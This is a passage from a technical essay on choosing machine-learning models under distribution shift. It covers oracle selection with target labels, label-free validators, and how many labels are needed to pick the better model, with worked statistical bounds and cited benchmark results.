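The most likely cause is weak baselines. Researchers rarely reimplement the older methods they use as baselines, so they may compare a carefully tuned new algorithm with a DANN that few people have ever tuned. Giving DANN its own 100 trials removed that disadvantage.

Musgrave and colleagues also averaged accuracy over classes instead of images, and they tested on target images the model had not seen, whereas papers usually report accuracy on the same images used for adaptation. For the methods that beat the source-only model, these two changes together lowered average accuracy from 67.9 to 66.5 percent on Office-Home and from 86.7 to 85.7 percent on Office31. This drop of about a point affects DANN as well as its rivals, so it can't explain much of the 12-point change in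 the lead. The effects of two other differences are harder to estimate. Holding out a fifth of the images left less data for training, which matters most on Office31 because it is small. All algorithms also shared one optimizer and batch size, which may have lowered the accuracy of some newer ones.

A separate experiment on 11 of the tasks shows the effect of the oracle. The researchers used three label-free validators (information maximization, DEV and SND) to choose among the checkpoints of all algorithms together. At first, the models that DEV and SND picked were only about as accurate as random guessing on every task. So the researchers discarded every model whose source accuracy was below 98 percent of the source-only model's, a cutoff they had set by looking at which models did best on the target. SND still picked models with chance-level accuracy on all 11 tasks. The table gives the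 losses for the other two validators on six of the tasks.

| Task | Best algorithm's lead over DANN, both with the oracle | Loss from choosing by information maximization | Loss from choosing by DEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits to modified digits | 2.1 | 41.1 | 28.3 |
| Office31, Amazon pictures to SLR photographs | 5.6 | 19.6 | 22.3 |
| Office-Home, art to product pictures | 5.1 | 5.6 | 12.6 |
| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 4.0 | 8.4 | 14.1 |
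| Office-Home, product pictures to art | 3.5 | 16.3 | 11.5 |
| Office-Home, photographs to clip art | 1.7 | 10.0 | 8.2 |

The best algorithm's lead over DANN is measured on held-out target images, and the loss from giving up the oracle is measured on the target training images, so small differences between the columns mean little. Still, the loss is larger than the lead in every row.

The losses were smaller when the algorithm was fixed in advance and the validator chose only its settings and checkpoint. MCC lost 3.3 points on average with DEV, and an algorithm called BSP lost only 1.2 with information maximization. BSP's small loss is weak evidence for the validator, because when an algorithm barely changes the model, a poor choice of settings or checkpoint makes little difference. On the digits, where BSP lost nothing, its oracle accuracy was 58.4 percent, compared with 57.7 for the source-only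 model. DANN's loss with information maximization ranged from 2.5 points on one Office-Home task to 25.0 on the digits, and a team with a new task can't tell in advance how large its loss will be.

In the 2023 benchmark by Ericsson and colleagues, about half of the gain from adaptation came from using target labels to select models. The benchmark allows a fairly direct estimate because it applied the same selection rule to the source-only models as to the adapted ones. With oracle selection, six algorithms averaged 69.9 percent over 21 pairs of domains and the source-only model averaged 65.6, a gain of 4.3 points. With selection by source accuracy, the averages were 65.6 and 63.5, a gain of 2.1 points. The ranking of the algorithms also changed. DANN was fourth of six under oracle selection but last under source accuracy, a point below the source-only model.

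### Models that adapt while in use

Test-time adaptation makes the choice harder because the model keeps changing while in use, and a bad setting can gradually ruin it. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) note in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* that most papers in this area list their final hyperparameters without explaining the choice. They knew of only two papers that had selected hyperparameters without target labels.

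They tested seven methods on five datasets of corrupted or otherwise shifted images. One method has nothing to tune, which leaves 30 method-dataset pairs. Each of the other six methods had eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, and EATA and SAR had eight more configurations for their own settings. The researchers chose among these using five surrogate rules that need no target labels: source accuracy, accuracy on another labeled benchmark, entropy, SND, and consistency, which checks whether predictions stay the same after small changes to the image. For comparison, they also selected with 100 randomly chosen target labels and with the oracle.

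Every surrogate failed in at least one case. On CIFAR100-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, the unadapted model had 53.6 percent accuracy. TENT, which minimizes entropy, could reach 60.2 percent, but only 5.3 percent when its settings were chosen by entropy. Similarly, choosing settings by consistency gave AdaContrast, a method that trains for consistent predictions, 3.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet-C, though it could reach 33.3 percent. Settings borrowed from another benchmark gave EATA 14.6 percent on ImageNet-C, compared with 36.0 percent for the oracle and 18.0 percent without adaptation. Source accuracy was the only surrogate that clearly separated working models from collapsed ones, though it often missed the best setting.

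The researchers' resulting rule of thumb was never to select by the quantity that the method already optimizes. Selecting by consistency for the entropy methods, and by SND for the consistency methods, usually came within a few percent of the oracle. The rule failed when they fed the models the same test images ten times. AdaContrast with settings chosen by SND had done well until then, but it fell to 7.4 percent on one dataset.

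Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, show that test-time adaptation can also face two situations that look the same without labels but have different best options. In their simplest model, adapting means subtracting a batch's average to undo a shift in the data. Because the average is noisy, correcting a small shift adds more error than it removes. The smallest shift worth correcting shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for batches of $n$ examples, so a selector needs evidence about whether the shift exceeds that threshold. In their experiments on real image benchmarks, changing only the order in which the images arrived could reverse which option was best, without changing any summary that ignores order. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) describes a practical version of the problem in medical image segmentation,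 where entropy and consistency fluctuate so much that results are unstable across medical centers.

With 100 target labels, the chosen setting was within one point of the oracle in 20 of the 30 cases, and the largest loss was 3.7 points. Cygert and colleagues conclude that all the surrogates are inferior to a tiny labeled test sample. That is true of reliability, because the labels prevented large losses like EATA's 21 points, but settings borrowed from another benchmark did as well as the 100 labels or better in 17 of the 30 cases.

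### How a stated rule changes the ranking

In domain generalization, a stricter version of the problem, the team has labels from several source domains but sees no target data before deployment, not even unlabeled images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets under three selection rules. For each algorithm and target domain, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings. The first rule chose among them by accuracy on held-out images from the source domains. The second left out one source domain at a time and used it for validation. The third, a restricted oracle, used accuracy on the target domain, but this was measured only once per run, after training ended, so it could not guide early stopping. They repeated the whole study three times to guard against an algorithm winning through a lucky search, and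 trained 45,900 networks in all.

No algorithm beat plain training on the pooled source domains by more than one percentage point under any of the rules. Under the first rule, plain training averaged 67.0 percent and the best algorithm averaged 67.2 percent. Under the oracle, the averages were 68.9 and 69.4 percent.

The ranking below first place did depend on the selection rule. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every domain, ranked eighth of nine under source-domain validation and second under the oracle. Nearly all of that jump came from Colored MNIST, a digit dataset in which color helps predict the label in the source domains but misleads in the hardest target domain. On that dataset, IRM scored 51.8 percent and plain training 52.0 under source-domain validation, compared with 70.2 and 58.5 under the oracle. On the other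 six datasets, IRM trailed plain training by about one point under source-domain validation and nearly two under the oracle.

The likely explanation, given in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), is that held-out source images contain the same misleading correlation as the training images, so the models that exploit it look best. Some of IRM's 20 settings relied less on color, but source-domain validation favored others. Whether IRM works on Colored MNIST therefore depends on how its settings are chosen.

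Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete. They accept oracle results for such algorithms as an intermediate step, provided researchers label them clearly and limit access to the target labels, since with unlimited access one could train on those labels. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses source-domain validation for fairness, but concedes that it may not be the best guide to target performance.

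### Is the oracle a fair upper bound?

People usually defend oracle selection by saying that it shows what a method could achieve and that it is fair as long as every method uses it. Wilson and Cook mention the first point in their 2018 survey, where they describe results tuned on target labels as a possible upper bound.

The oracle is needed as an upper bound. With it, a team can tell whether its pool contains no good model or its validator failed to find one, and Xiong and colleagues could not have computed the selection gaps they measured in medical images without it. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) makes the same point about a method that scores several altered copies, or views, of an image and keeps the best ones. It argues that although the oracle is not a method, one can say that a score captures 4.5 percent of the available improvement only by comparing the score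 with the oracle.

The claim about fairness needs more support, and the best evidence for it comes from ordinary supervised learning. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks. In each run they drew 30 hyperparameter settings and chose one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, choosing by test accuracy gained nothing in 48 percent of runs, almost always because both rules picked the same model. On the language task they report in most detail, the figure was only 13 percent. But even with that task included, the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Tuning all the models on the test set barely changed their ranking.

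This result doesn't carry over to adaptation. Fregonara and colleagues compared selection on the test set with selection on a labeled validation set from the same distribution, so using the test set could only add a fit to the chance features of that sample. In adaptation, the alternative is a score computed without labels, so using target labels also adds information about which models work on the target at all. The losses of 5 to 40 points in the rerun by Musgrave and colleagues come mostly from lacking that information.

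*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that the oracle favors algorithms with more hyperparameters and training tricks, since these have more freedom to fit the target data. A simple calculation shows when this should happen. Suppose an algorithm's accuracy over its $K$ settings varies like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The oracle's choice then has an expected accuracy of

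$$\mu + m_K\,\sigma, \qquad m_8 \approx 1.42,\quad m_{16} \approx 1.77,\quad m_{100} \approx 2.51$$

Two algorithms can both average 60 percent accuracy across trials but have different standard deviations, such as $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 4$ percentage points. If target labels are used to pick the best of 100 trials for each, the selected accuracy is about 62.5 percent for the first and 70 percent for the second, although a team choosing a trial at random can expect 60 percent from either. Giving both algorithms the same number of trials therefore doesn't make the comparison neutral. The spread in accuracy matters more than the number of trials, since doubling the trials from 8 to 16 adds only $0.35\,\sigma$.

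AdaContrast and MEMO fit this pattern in the test-time study. On CIFAR100-C, AdaContrast beat MEMO by 64.4 to 61.3 percent with oracle-selected settings, but MEMO won by 60.8 to 48.5 with each method's median setting. MEMO returns to its original state after every image, so a bad setting can't do lasting harm, although this makes it about ten times slower. MEMO ranked fourth overall under oracle selection but first or second under every surrogate. However, selecting by source accuracy found AdaContrast's 64.4 percent setting without any target labels, and it nearly matched the oracle for AdaContrast on all five datasets. Wide variation across settings is therefore a problem only if the team has no validator that can find a good setting.

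The evidence that extra *settings* help is weaker. EATA, with 16 configurations instead of eight, ranked second under the oracle, but four of the five surrogates ranked it below TENT, which was sixth under the oracle. This is consistent with the predicted bias, but SAR also had 16 configurations and came out slightly behind TENT on both sets of corrupted images even under the oracle. In the rerun by Musgrave and colleagues, three algorithms had four settings of their own to search, the most of any. With 100 trials each, one of the three did well on Office-Home, and the other two averaged less than the source-only model. A fixed budget seems to remove most of the advantage of having many settings, because the search covers each one more thinly. Published papers rarely have such a budget, so an author can keep tuning a new method until it wins.

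### What papers disclose now

In 2021, Saito and colleagues asked researchers to report in every adaptation paper how they chose their hyperparameters, and to publish the code they used to choose them. Some recent papers do this, but their selection rules differ.

In one set of experiments, *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects its own model using a label-free score computed from the predictions. Unusually, it also states that all the methods it compares against report their best accuracy according to the target labels. A win under those conditions is stronger evidence than a win when both sides use target labels to select models. The table does mix two selection rules, which You and colleagues had called unfair in 2019, but here the unfairness works against the new method.

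*Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) states plainly that its method adapts to unlabeled tissue images but uses a separate labeled validation set to choose the configuration. It cites an earlier study whose researchers labeled 300 target images by hand for the same purpose. Readers can therefore see that the method needs labels, which was impossible with most of the papers from before 2021.

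A comparison may still be unfair when a paper discloses how it used target labels. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* tunes the two parameters of its rule by cross-fitting, dividing the data into five parts and scoring each part with parameters chosen on the other four. It leaves the baseline at its published setting and describes the comparison as biased against the new rule. That description is doubtful because, although cross-fitting prevents an image's own label from influencing its score, the new rule still benefits from labeled images of the same kind, while the baseline gets none.

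These examples don't show what most researchers do, because papers that explain their selection rule are easier to find. Finding the 2021 mismatches required reading the code, and judging work from 2025 and 2026 fairly would require the same. There is reason not to expect too much of recent work, since Fregonara and colleagues list well-known vision and language implementations that still tune on the same data they use to report results. One is the official training example for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, which keeps the checkpoint that scores best on its evaluation set.

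*Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026), which derives guarantees for deciding whether a model should adapt at all, sets a stricter standard than disclosure. It holds that a method should be credited with an advantage only if both sides of the comparison get the same number of target labels. Some versions of the paper's own method use target labels to estimate how the relation between images and labels has changed, so the paper compares them with using the same labels to measure each candidate's error directly.

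## How many labels it takes to pick the better model

Giving each method the same number of labels makes a comparison fair, but a team also needs to know how many labels to buy. Suppose the team with the drawings buys labels for 200 randomly chosen drawings and uses them only to choose among its 1,500 candidates. Whether 200 is enough depends mostly on how much the candidates differ in accuracy. The standard formulas ignore these differences and give discouragingly large label counts.

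### Measuring every candidate

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of $n$ independent observations between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true mean. Each labeled drawing gives one observation of a model, 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. If $e$ is the model's true error and $\hat e$ its error on the labeled drawings, then

$$P(|\hat e - e| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

To know the error within one point with 95 percent confidence, set $t = 0.01$ and the right-hand side to 0.05:

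$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2t^2} = \frac{3.69}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400$$

Oliver and colleagues made this calculation in 2018, rounded the result to nearly 20,000 labels and called it disheartening. The semi-supervised methods they compared often differed by about a point or less, and the training sets had only 1,000 or 4,000 labels. Because $t$ is squared, a margin of error ten times as wide requires a hundredth as many labels. With its 200 labels, the team can measure one model's error to within 9.6 points.

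Choosing a model is a different task, since the team can accept any candidate whose accuracy is close to the best. Let $\varepsilon$ be the loss it will tolerate, and suppose that every candidate's measured error is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its true error. The candidate with the lowest measured error, $s$, then has a true error at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the truly best candidate, $b$:

$$e_s \le \hat e_s + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \le \hat e_b + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \le e_b + \varepsilon$$

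The middle step holds because $s$ has the lowest measured error. By Hoeffding's inequality, any one measurement is off by $\varepsilon/2$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. The probability that at least one of $K$ measurements is off by that much is at most $K$ times as large. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For 1,500 candidates, a tolerated loss of 5 points and a 5 percent risk of failure, the formula gives about 8,800 labels. The number of candidates makes little difference because the formula uses its logarithm, so 15 candidates would still need about 5,100 labels. The tolerated loss matters far more. Getting within one point of the best of 1,500 candidates would take about 220,000 labels, and with 200 labels the formula guarantees only a model within 33 points of the best.

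### Comparing candidates on the same examples

These guarantees are much too pessimistic for typical cases. Hoeffding's inequality must hold even for a model that is wrong half the time, when the measured error rate is noisiest. At a 10 percent error rate, the usual normal approximation gives about 3,500 labels for one-point precision instead of 18,400. The formula for $K$ candidates also adds up the risks of failure for all 1,500 models, although the 50 checkpoints of one training run may make nearly the same mistakes.

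The formula also requires an accurate measurement of every candidate, although the team only needs to know which is better. Because all the candidates classify the same labeled drawings, a sample that happens to contain many easy ones raises every score and may not change the ranking.

A paired comparison takes advantage of this. For each labeled drawing, let $D$ be 1 if only model A is right, $-1$ if only model B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of $D$ is the accuracy gap $\Delta$. If exactly one of the models is right on a share $d$ of the drawings, the variance of $D$ is $d - \Delta^2$. A 95 percent confidence interval around a measured gap of $\Delta$ excludes zero when

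$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}} < \Delta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n > \frac{3.84\,(d-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

If models A and B are 2 points apart, with only A right on 6 percent of drawings and only B right on 4 percent, then $d = 0.10$ and $\Delta = 0.02$, and the comparison needs about 960 random labels. The formula for $K$ candidates would require 21,900 for the same pair. Only about 96 of the 960 labels would fall on drawings where exactly one model is right. The rest don't help tell the models apart, which is a reason to choose the examples deliberately.

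With 960 labels, the result is conclusive only if the measured gap is at least 2 points, which will happen about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent requires about 1,950 labels. But a team can choose a model without a conclusive result by shipping whichever of the two scores higher. That will be the better model 90 percent of the time with 410 labels and 81 percent of the time with 200.

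The table shows the same calculation for other gaps. The disagreement rates are illustrative, and the smallest counts are rough because the normal approximation is poor there.

| True gap in accuracy | Share of examples on which only one model is right | Labels for a 95% interval that excludes zero | Labels for a 90% chance of picking the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 30% | 25 | 11 |
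| 10 points | 20% | 73 | 31 |
| 5 points | 15% | 230 | 97 |
| 2 points | 10% | 960 | 410 |
| 1 point | 10% | 3,800 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 points | 10% | 15,400 | 6,600 |

A few dozen labels can therefore be enough to tell a good model from a poor one, but telling two good models apart can take thousands. The closer two models are, the less accuracy a team loses by picking the wrong one, so failing to separate models half a point apart does little harm. Before buying any labels, the team can also estimate how much the choice matters by counting how often the two models' predictions differ on the unlabeled drawings. If they differ on 1 percent of drawings, the models' accuracies can't be more than one point apart.

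Pairing also helps with a large pool. Suppose the team wants to rule out 1,499 candidates, each 5 points worse than the best model, and that when each candidate is compared with the best model, exactly one of the two is right on 10 percent of drawings. Bernstein's inequality, which unlike Hoeffding's accounts for the variance, then guarantees the result with about 950 labels instead of 8,800. Because the guarantee also covers unfavorable cases, fewer labels are typically needed.

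Choosing from a large pool of models inflates the winner's score. If 1,500 models were all 80 percent accurate and made their mistakes independently, the top score on 100 labeled drawings would be about 92 percent. Real models share many mistakes, which reduces the inflation, but the team would still need fresh labels to measure its chosen model's accuracy.

### What happened with small validation sets

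Oliver and colleagues tested these calculations in semi-supervised learning. They had objected to papers that tuned on seven times as many SVHN labels as they trained on, and they considered a validation set a tenth the size of the training set realistic. They took models that each semi-supervised method had produced from 1,000 labels and measured their errors on ten random validation sets of each size they tested, including this one.

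A validation set of 1,000 images was large enough to tell some of the methods apart, but one of 100 images was not. The methods' error rates on the full test set ranged from 5.35 to 7.62 percent, a spread of 2.3 points. On 100 images, a single mistake changes the error rate by one point, and a 5.6 percent error rate has a standard error of 2.3 points from sampling alone, which is as large as the spread between the best and worst methods.

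Because the methods' scores might rise and fall together on the same validation set, Oliver and colleagues repeated the analysis with paired differences. They compared each method with the Π-Model, which trains a network to give stable predictions when its input or internal workings vary at random. At realistic validation set sizes, the overlap between the error bars was still larger than the differences between the methods.

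The paired formula gives a similar answer. Virtual adversarial training, which keeps predictions stable under the small input changes most likely to alter them, had a test error 1.56 points below the Π-Model's. If exactly one of the two models was right on 6 percent of the images, telling them apart would take about 940 labels. This is consistent with the methods being partly distinguishable at 1,000 images but not at 100.

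Some researchers responded by tuning on smaller validation sets. In *DMT*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tuned a semi-supervised method on 200 CIFAR-10 images, where most earlier work had used 5,000. They observed that 200 images can hardly separate two models half a percentage point apart, since that gap is one image. With 4,000 training labels, their method beat the most closely related one by only 0.19 points on the test set.

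Scoring each correct answer by the probability the model assigned to it, instead of giving it 1 point, can extract more information from each image. This helped in comparing a few settings of similar models, but it worked poorly between models trained with and without mixup, a technique that blends training examples and changes how confident a model is. The score depends on confidence as well as accuracy. A model that is right on 92 percent of images and gives those answers an average probability of 0.90 scores 0.828, which is lower than the 0.855 for a model that is right on only 90 percent but with an average probability of 0.95.

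Taherkhani, Kazemi and colleagues (2020) repeated the warning and the Hoeffding calculation in *Matching Distributions via Optimal Transport for Semi-Supervised Learning*, and examined small validation sets in an appendix. But for their main SVHN results, they trained on 1,000 labels and still used the standard validation set of 7,325 labeled images.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification*, found that the problem was still widespread five years after the original warning. The most extreme case in their review was USB, a 2022 benchmark that trained models with 80 or 400 labels on TissueMNIST, a set of small images of kidney cells, and tuned them with 23,640. Another benchmark did no tuning on one dataset, on the grounds that a small validation set would be unreliable. A hospital with a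 few hundred labels can't learn from either approach whether it should tune.

### Why tuning can still work

Huang and colleagues tested this on four medical datasets. They had 400 validation images for the kidney cells, 450 for PathMNIST (tissue from colorectal cancer slides), 235 for TMED-2 (ultrasound images of the heart) and 600 for AIROGS (photographs of the retina). The validation set was as large as the training set on three of the datasets and about 14 percent as large on TMED-2, which had 1,660 training labels. All four proportions are larger than the tenth that Oliver and colleagues had in mind.

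The comparison covered 16 methods. Three used only the labeled images, six were semi-supervised, and seven were self-supervised, meaning they first learned a representation from unlabeled images and then trained a classifier on the labeled ones. Each method had the same amount of time on one graphics processor, from 25 to 100 hours depending on the dataset. A program repeatedly drew random hyperparameter settings and trained a model with them. After every pass through the data, it measured the model's performance on the validation set and kept the best model so far.

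As the search went on, the test accuracy of the models it kept rose roughly steadily for all 16 methods. This suggests that the validation scores were not mostly noise, because noisy scores would have led the search to keep replacing models with ones that were no better on the test set. But the curves alone are not conclusive, because some of the early rise must come from the first models still being trained.

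In a second, more informative experiment, Huang and colleagues compared tuning with borrowing the best settings from another dataset, either CIFAR-10 or the kidney cells. Borrowing needs no validation set, so those runs could train on the validation images too. Tuning beat both sets of borrowed settings in 22 of the 33 combinations of method and dataset they compared. The table shows test results for some of the widest differences, given as balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy over the classes so that common classes don't dominate.

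| Method and dataset | Tuned | Settings from kidney cells | Settings from CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch, retina | 77.1 | 61.8 | training diverged |
| MixMatch, heart | 94.7 | 92.7 | 74.7 |
| Mean Teacher, heart | 93.7 | 91.2 | 58.3 |
| Mean Teacher, cancer tissue | 68.2 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| FlexMatch, retina | 67.2 | 72.8 | 74.5 |

In ten of the 11 cases where tuning was not the best option, it trailed the better set of borrowed settings by at most 3.5 points. The exception was FlexMatch on the retina images, where it trailed by 7.3 points. It is hard to say why, because the borrowed settings came with 600 more training images, and the validation set was also noisier than its size suggests. Only 60 of its 600 images showed glaucoma, so misclassifying one of them lowered balanced accuracy by 0.83 points, compared with 0.17 points for plain accuracy.

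When the borrowed settings failed, they did much more damage. Mean Teacher lost 35 points on the heart images with settings from CIFAR-10, a gap that would almost certainly show on a validation set of 235 images. If exactly one of the two models was right on 40 percent of the images, about ten labels would be enough to reveal the gap. The choice of checkpoint can matter too. Huang and colleagues saw neighboring checkpoints with similarly low training losses differ by more than 5 points in test accuracy.

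Both studies can be right. Oliver and colleagues compared methods after an unusually thorough search had found good settings for each, so only small differences remained. Huang and colleagues started their search with random settings, some of which were terrible, and a small validation set could eliminate the terrible ones without reliably ranking the good ones.

In their comparison of methods on the cancer tissue, the tuned MixMatch models beat the tuned Mean Teacher models by 14 points. If the two disagreed on 20 percent of images, about 35 labels would establish that lead, and the validation set had 450. DINO, a self-supervised method, was 0.3 points ahead of MixMatch. Confirming that lead at 10 percent disagreement would take about 49,000 labels, so even the test set of 7,180 images was far too small.

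Huang and colleagues' experiment therefore supports their recommendation that hospitals tune, but it gives less support for a fine-grained ranking of methods. They split each dataset into training and validation images only once, and they acknowledge that several splits would have been better.

### Selecting medical models with five to 25 labels

Xiong and colleagues tested much smaller budgets in their 2026 study of domain adaptation for medical images. In each of the eleven scenarios, they labeled a small random sample of the target validation set, then selected the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on that sample from the pooled checkpoints of all algorithms. For brain scans, where the validation set had about 100 examples, they tested budgets of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 labels. For X-rays and eye images, the budgets ranged from 1 to 5 percent of the set. They drew ten random samples at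 each budget and averaged the results.

The table groups their balanced accuracies by type of image. It also shows the ensemble of models nominated by label-free validators, the best validator chosen in hindsight, and the oracle.

| Scenarios | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Budget 4 | Budget 5 | Ensemble | Best validator | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans (5) | 79.0 | 81.0 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 84.6 | 87.6 | 85.2 | 92.5 |
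| Chest X-rays (4) | 77.2 | 78.6 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 72.7 | 77.8 | 83.6 |
| Eye images (2) | 59.7 | 61.1 | 62.2 | 62.9 | 63.5 | 64.8 | 61.4 | 66.5 |
| All 11 | 74.8 | 76.5 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 79.5 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 84.5 |

Averaged over all scenarios, selecting models with the largest label budget worked better than both label-free approaches but still fell 5.0 points short of the oracle. Labels helped most on the X-rays. On the transfer from general chest X-rays to children's chest X-rays, the largest budget reduced the gap to the oracle from the best validator's 10.6 points to 4.7. On the transfer where the ensemble reached only 55.1 percent accuracy, 1 percent of the labels was enough to pick a model with 77.1 percent accuracy.

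However, labeling even 1 percent of a collection can be a lot of work. Xiong and colleagues note that 1 percent of RSNA, the largest of the X-ray collections, is over 260 images. Selecting models with labels did worse on the brain scans, where the labeling budgets are easier to interpret. With 25 labeled scans, the selected models averaged 84.6 percent. The ensemble reached 87.6 percent without any labels and was ahead in all five brain-scan scenarios.

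Five labels leave many candidates tied. A checkpoint with 93 percent accuracy gets all five right 70 percent of the time. One with 80 percent accuracy does so 33 percent of the time, and a pool of 1,500 may contain hundreds of checkpoints at that level. With 25 labels, the chances of a perfect score fall to 16 percent and 0.4 percent, respectively. The extra labels remove most of the mediocre checkpoints, but they also create many chances for a slightly worse checkpoint to outscore the best one by luck.

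The brain-scan results probably also overstate the accuracy of labeled selection, because the scans used to choose a checkpoint were among the roughly 100 used to measure its accuracy. If the chosen checkpoint classified every labeled scan correctly, and balanced accuracy is treated as ordinary accuracy, then an overall score of 79.0 percent with five labels means 77.9 percent on the other 95 scans. With 25 labels, an overall score of 84.6 percent means 79.5 percent on the other 75. The reported gain of 5.6 points would then be only 1.6 points on scans not used for selection. The overlap matters much less for the X-rays and eye images, where the labeled part was never more than 5 percent of the set.

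A hospital with 25 or 30 labels might do better to use them to check the ensemble than to rank 1,500 checkpoints. In the X-ray transfer where the ensemble failed, it was 20 points less accurate than the model selected with the best validator. If exactly one of the two was right on 35 percent of the images, labeling about 30 randomly chosen images would be enough to detect the failure.

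## How much a choice worth a few bits can change

A choice between only two options can have a large effect on accuracy. A check on the ensemble decides only whether to trust it, but in that X-ray transfer the right decision gave accuracy 20 points higher than the wrong one.

Information theory measures a choice in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of $K$ candidates takes at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 1 bit for two candidates and about 10.6 bits for 1,500. It takes fewer if some candidates are much more likely to win than others.

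When a team uses labels only to choose from a fixed pool, the labels can contribute no more than these selection bits to the final model. If the 200 labeled drawings show ten kinds of animal in equal numbers, their labels hold about 660 bits. A choice among 1,500 models can use at most 1.6 percent of that, a limit that doesn't apply to training on the labels.

### One bit can be worth 80 points

If a classifier that tells drawn cats from drawn dogs is right 90 percent of the time, reversing all its answers gives a second classifier that is right 10 percent of the time. Choosing between them takes one bit and changes accuracy by 80 percentage points. The choice also needs very few labels. A single labeled drawing identifies the better classifier with probability 0.9, and the majority of three drawings does so with probability $0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$.

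At the other extreme, a choice among 1,500 models that all have 80 percent accuracy is worth 10.6 bits but cannot improve accuracy. Compared with picking at random, a choice can raise expected accuracy by at most the difference between the best model's accuracy and the pool's average.

Training had already found a feature that distinguishes the animals, and the labeled drawing only settled which side was which animal. The bit that separates the two classifiers therefore contains no information about what cats look like. Unlabeled data can't supply that bit, as the two worlds with opposite labels showed.

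Language models provide a less clear-cut example. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, on math word problems. They froze the model and trained only 13 numbers, which control the size of fixed random changes throughout the network. At 16 bits each, the numbers take up 208 bits. Training them raised accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, from 76 to 91 percent.

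That gain may be overstated, because another table in the paper, which takes its baseline from earlier work, lists the untrained model at 88.2 percent. In that table, training 13 numbers still raised the average over six math benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1 percent. Those 13 numbers take up 208 bits, enough for only 26 characters of plain text, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training, and they found that Llama models needed larger updates.

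In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) replaced the reinforcement learning with a search that is closer to choosing from a pool. Their program proposes a few numbers, loads them into the model, counts how many training problems the model solves, and uses the counts to decide what to try next. The correct answers affect the result only through these counts. With four numbers or fewer, the search generally did about as well as reinforcement learning or better.

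### What few bits do guarantee

Although a small number of bits doesn't limit how much a choice is worth, it does limit how far the winner's validation score can mislead. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied an analyst who computes many statistics from the same data and then decides which one to report. Their result applies directly to choosing a model. If the validation score is an average over $n$ independent examples, with a loss between 0 and 1 on each, then

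$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overestimate}] \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2n}}$$

The overestimate is the winner's validation accuracy minus its true accuracy, and the expectation is over repeated draws of the validation set. $I$ is the mutual information between the choice and the candidates' validation scores, in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). It measures how much the choice depends on which examples were sampled. It is zero if the team picks a model before looking at the labels, and it can't exceed $\ln K$.

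The case $I = \ln K$ has a short proof, which also shows where the logarithm comes from. Let $z_i$ be the amount by which the sample overestimates candidate $i$. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda z_i}] \le e^{\lambda^2/8n}$ for any positive $\lambda$ (here just a number used in the proof). The largest of $K$ positive terms is at most their sum, so

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i z_i]} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \max_i z_i}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda z_i}\right] \le K e^{\lambda^2/8n}$$

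Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i z_i] \le \frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8n}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{8n\ln K}$, where it equals $\sqrt{\ln K/(2n)}$. Whichever candidate the team picks, its overestimate is no larger than the maximum.

With 200 labels and two candidates, $I$ is at most 0.693 and the expected overestimate is at most 4.2 points. With 1,500 candidates, $I$ is at most 7.31 and the limit on the expected overestimate rises to 13.5 points. Having 750 times as many candidates therefore makes the limit only about three times as large.

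The limit is lower when one candidate is clearly better. If one of two models would score higher on 99 percent of possible validation sets, $I$ is at most 0.056 nats, and the expected overestimate with 200 labels is at most 1.2 points.

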